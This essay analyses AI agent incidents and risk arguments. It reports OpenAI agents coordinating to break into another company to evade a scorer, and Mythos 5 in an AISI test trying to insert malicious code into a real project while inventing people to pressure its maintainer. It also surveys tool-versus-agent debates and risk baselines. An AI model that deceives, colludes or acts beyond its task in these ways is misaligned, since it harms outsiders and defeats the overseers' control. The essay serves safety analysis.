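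The agents seem to have wanted information about the scoring program. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They broke into another company to get round this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

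The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions in advance, and could redact non-public information. The investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at the company and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

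### The test of Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK's AISI found that agents in one of its tests had acted against outsiders. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people online to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

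Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs had been independent, ten runs at that rate would have had about a 90% chance of producing at least one such action, but one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also warns that a few events under very specific conditions can't show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

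AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. These causes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since in some runs the agent targeted outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

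Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames the set-up. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, replies that developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this behaviour and still can't. Both can be right, because AISI did ask for hacking, but only of a simulated network, and a safe agent would need to respect the difference between that network and a stranger's project.

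One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in simulation. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, showing that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then let the model carry on, and separately asked it about the situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

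Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its conduct. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three of them. An instruction in a summary may also carry less weight than one from the user.

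Even with those reservations, the experiment is evidence against judging an agent by questioning it. If a model's own answers are a poor guide to what it does on a long task, a fuzzer's record is probably no better.

### Would a dedicated security tool have done the same?

If AISI had given its challenge to a fuzzer, somebody would have had to point the fuzzer at a program on the simulated network, and it would probably have failed. It could not have written to a maintainer or invented colleagues to support its case. A fuzzer given an impossible task just runs without finding anything, whereas OpenAI's agents had a reason to look elsewhere when their task was impossible.

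Security tools sometimes hit the wrong target. For example, a scanner given a mistyped address will probe a stranger's network. In that case a person made the mistake, and the scanner ran the same probes it runs on any target. Its makers could have listed in advance every kind of message it might send.

The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge are a harder comparison. In this 2016 contest, held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, seven computers attacked and repaired software with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, was both a dedicated security tool and highly autonomous. But it worked on a simplified operating system designed for the contest, inside a closed network, and could only analyse, attack and patch programs. It would probably have made no progress on AISI's challenge, and it would not have deceived anyone while trying.

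Products like AISLE's, which build a dedicated tool around general models, are less clear-cut. If the software only lets the model read code and return a report, the model can't contact a maintainer. If it gives the same model a command line and an internet connection, AISI's result is a reason to worry, even if the product is called a dedicated tool.

AISI could have confined Mythos 5 as tightly as a fuzzer, and a defender of the comparison argument might call the test unfair for that reason. AISI has since begun building finer controls on internet access. Confining a system's actions is a good way to make premise 4 true again. But people buy a general agent largely because it can take steps they didn't foresee, so each restriction makes it less useful to them. The restriction also has to work, and OpenAI's agents made contact with one another even though they weren't supposed to.

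### Can powerful AI stay a tool?

People argued about whether to give AI systems this kind of freedom long before any system could do much with it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky's best argument was that almost all software keeps the calculation separate from the action, so programmers can leave out the action. On his account, a program that only displays its results has no reason to trick anyone.

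Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky at length and disagrees with him. Part of the argument is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the speed of the whole process. People also become the less reliable part of the system. In chess contests where humans teamed up with computers, the humans were losing games by around 2007 through errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

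Gwern also argues that agents will be more capable than tools, because a system that can choose what to examine, run an experiment and try again will learn more than one that can't. And an agent can always do what a tool does, by choosing not to act. Mythos Preview's bug-hunting fits the first point well, since the model could run a program to check whether a suspected bug was real, while the models in AISLE's first test got a single question.

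The claim that an agent can always behave like a tool is weaker. It holds only if the agent knows when not to act, and Gwern grants that the agent would need enough data to learn this. The incidents of July 2026 are evidence that leading models hadn't learned it reliably. An agent also doesn't need the freedom to contact strangers in order to choose which data to study. Some trading programs run with almost no supervision but can place only a few kinds of order.

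Others doubt that the distinction between tool and agent is reliable. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical planning program that has to find the best plan using its owner's resources. The program is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The owner can still refuse if they notice what the plan involves. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"?*, a supporter of the tool view concedes that defining the two more exactly makes it harder to be confident that most powerful systems will be tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training systems to solve harder problems makes them behave more like agents, whether or not their developers want that.

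Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offered a more developed alternative. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a limited task and budget. A service that designs bridges doesn't need long-term goals of its own, and society could have almost every useful ability without building one agent that has them all. He didn't dismiss worries about agents, and in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he described their importance as "assumed, not debated".

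Drexler's model describes well how one might want to organise AI, but the Hugging Face attack poses a problem for it. Each of OpenAI's agents had one limited task and was supposed to have no contact with the others. Once connected, they ran a campaign that nobody had assigned to any of them. Drexler could fairly answer that the boundaries between services have to be enforced. Safety then depends on that enforcement, which a list of the separate services doesn't describe.

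Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these are less dangerous. AlphaFold is extremely capable at one task, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only on roads. A system with all three could replace people instead of helping them, and might be very hard to stop. This explains why Stockfish is harmless despite its strength. The argument's weakness is that anyone with a scaffold can easily add autonomy later, turning a model that answers questions into one that acts. Systems without all three properties can also be dangerous, such as a narrow model that helps an expert design a pathogen.

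Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, advises against using general models for every job in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, a passage from the New York Times. He lists studies in which general models deceived their operators or attempted blackmail, and argues that AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems won't misbehave in that way because they operate within much narrower limits. He is surely right about deception and blackmail, but it doesn't follow that narrow systems are safe. A developer who followed his advice would also have to find a narrow system for every job, and for many jobs none exists.

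In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control, and reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning defences that work whatever the AI does.

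The AISI incident partly supports their account. An ordinary code review stopped the attack, and AISI's main advice to the public was to keep up standard security practices. But AISI also says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The Hugging Face attack fits their account less well. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so a policy of testing before trusting did not protect Hugging Face.

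### Autonomous but narrow, general but passive

Some of the worst automated accidents involved no general ability. In January 2003, a 376-byte computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. It needed no instructions after its release, but it could only send copies of itself.

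In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, legitimate trading programs that could do little except buy and sell briefly wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in share value. According to American regulators, a fund company started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% at its lowest point and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some economists, and the exchange where the contracts traded, think the regulators gave the selling program too much of the blame.

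A system with few possible actions isn't necessarily safe, because risk also depends on how much damage each action can do and how fast the system can repeat it. For example, a chess program's moves are harmless at any speed, but a trading program can do harm by placing sell orders quickly.

| System | What it can do | What it does when its route is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Choose chess moves | Plays on and loses |
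| Slammer | Copy itself | Tries the next address |
| The selling program of 2010 | Choose the size and timing of orders | Waits, then goes on selling |
| A chatbot without tools | Answer questions on almost anything | Offers another answer |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Almost anything a person can do online | Looks for a different route, including through strangers |

General agents differ most from older autonomous software in the last column. Slammer did the same thing everywhere, so engineers could block it everywhere once they had identified its traffic. In 2010, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough to stop the fall. A fixed defence is much less reliable against an agent that can respond by trying something else.

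The comparison argument can still be sound for narrow autonomous systems. If a bank replaces one selling program with another that places the same orders under the same limits, the old program's record is good evidence about the new one. The bank has to compare the programs' limits as well as how well they sell.

A chatbot without tools is the opposite case, with broad abilities and hardly any autonomy. It can give dangerous advice and help someone combine other tools, so premise 4 may fail for other reasons, but it can't carry out a plan without its user. That limit offers less protection when the user follows every suggestion without checking it, because the chatbot is then choosing the steps. *AGI isn't just a technology* describes agency as a spectrum. A model can move along it without new training, so a risk assessment of the chatbot stops applying once somebody gives the model access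 to a command line.

### No baseline for loss of control

For misuse, risk modellers can at least try to estimate what would happen without AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks. They model the risk with four quantities:

yearly risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimate these for attackers who use little or no AI, and then ask experts how much a given model would change each one. Suppose 1,000 criminals each make two attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage. The baseline damage is $2 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 1.5%, it adds $1 million a year, bringing the total to $3 million.

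Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control too, though they say some fields may need specific adaptations. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a course its operators don't want and can't readily stop. Here the system takes the place of the attacker. Without AI there are no such attackers, so the first quantity and the baseline are both zero. Calculating how many times the model multiplies the risk would then mean dividing by zero. Subtracting the baseline still works, but the marginal risk is then the same as the total risk.

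The comparison argument doesn't apply in this situation because no calculator, fuzzer or synthesis planner has ever brought in 700 copies of itself to attack a company unrelated to its task.

Worms and trading programs have also done damage before anyone could stop them, so they are a useful baseline for estimating how fast an automated failure can spread. They can't be used to estimate how often a system will deceive someone to finish a job. An earlier language model would be a closer match and could show whether conduct is improving, but it would be a post-AI baseline that already includes the risk from general models.

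Human workers may be the best comparison available. AISI could give its challenge to 43 professional security testers and count how many tried to deceive an outsider. If none did, the true rate among such testers would probably be below about 7%, compared with the 21% observed for Mythos 5. That would help a company decide whether to replace its testers with agents. But a human tester isn't a specialized tool, has a career to lose, and can't quickly be copied a thousand times.

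A claim that the risk of losing control of a system is small therefore needs direct evidence about what the system can access, how it behaves over long tasks and how quickly people can stop it.

### How long systems can work alone

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

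The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

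A time horizon measures a model's ability, not whether it stays within its instructions. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, and most people wouldn't leave an agent that fails half the time alone with anything important. A fuzzer can run unattended for a year, but the measure hardly applies to it because it repeats one kind of step.

Longer tasks still matter for risk, because they allow more time for something to go wrong before a person checks. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of going beyond its instructions in each hour's worth of work, and nobody checks until the end. On a 27-hour task, the chance that it does so at least once is about 2.7%. If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would grow about tenfold, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At the same hourly rate, the chance on a task of that length would be about 24%.
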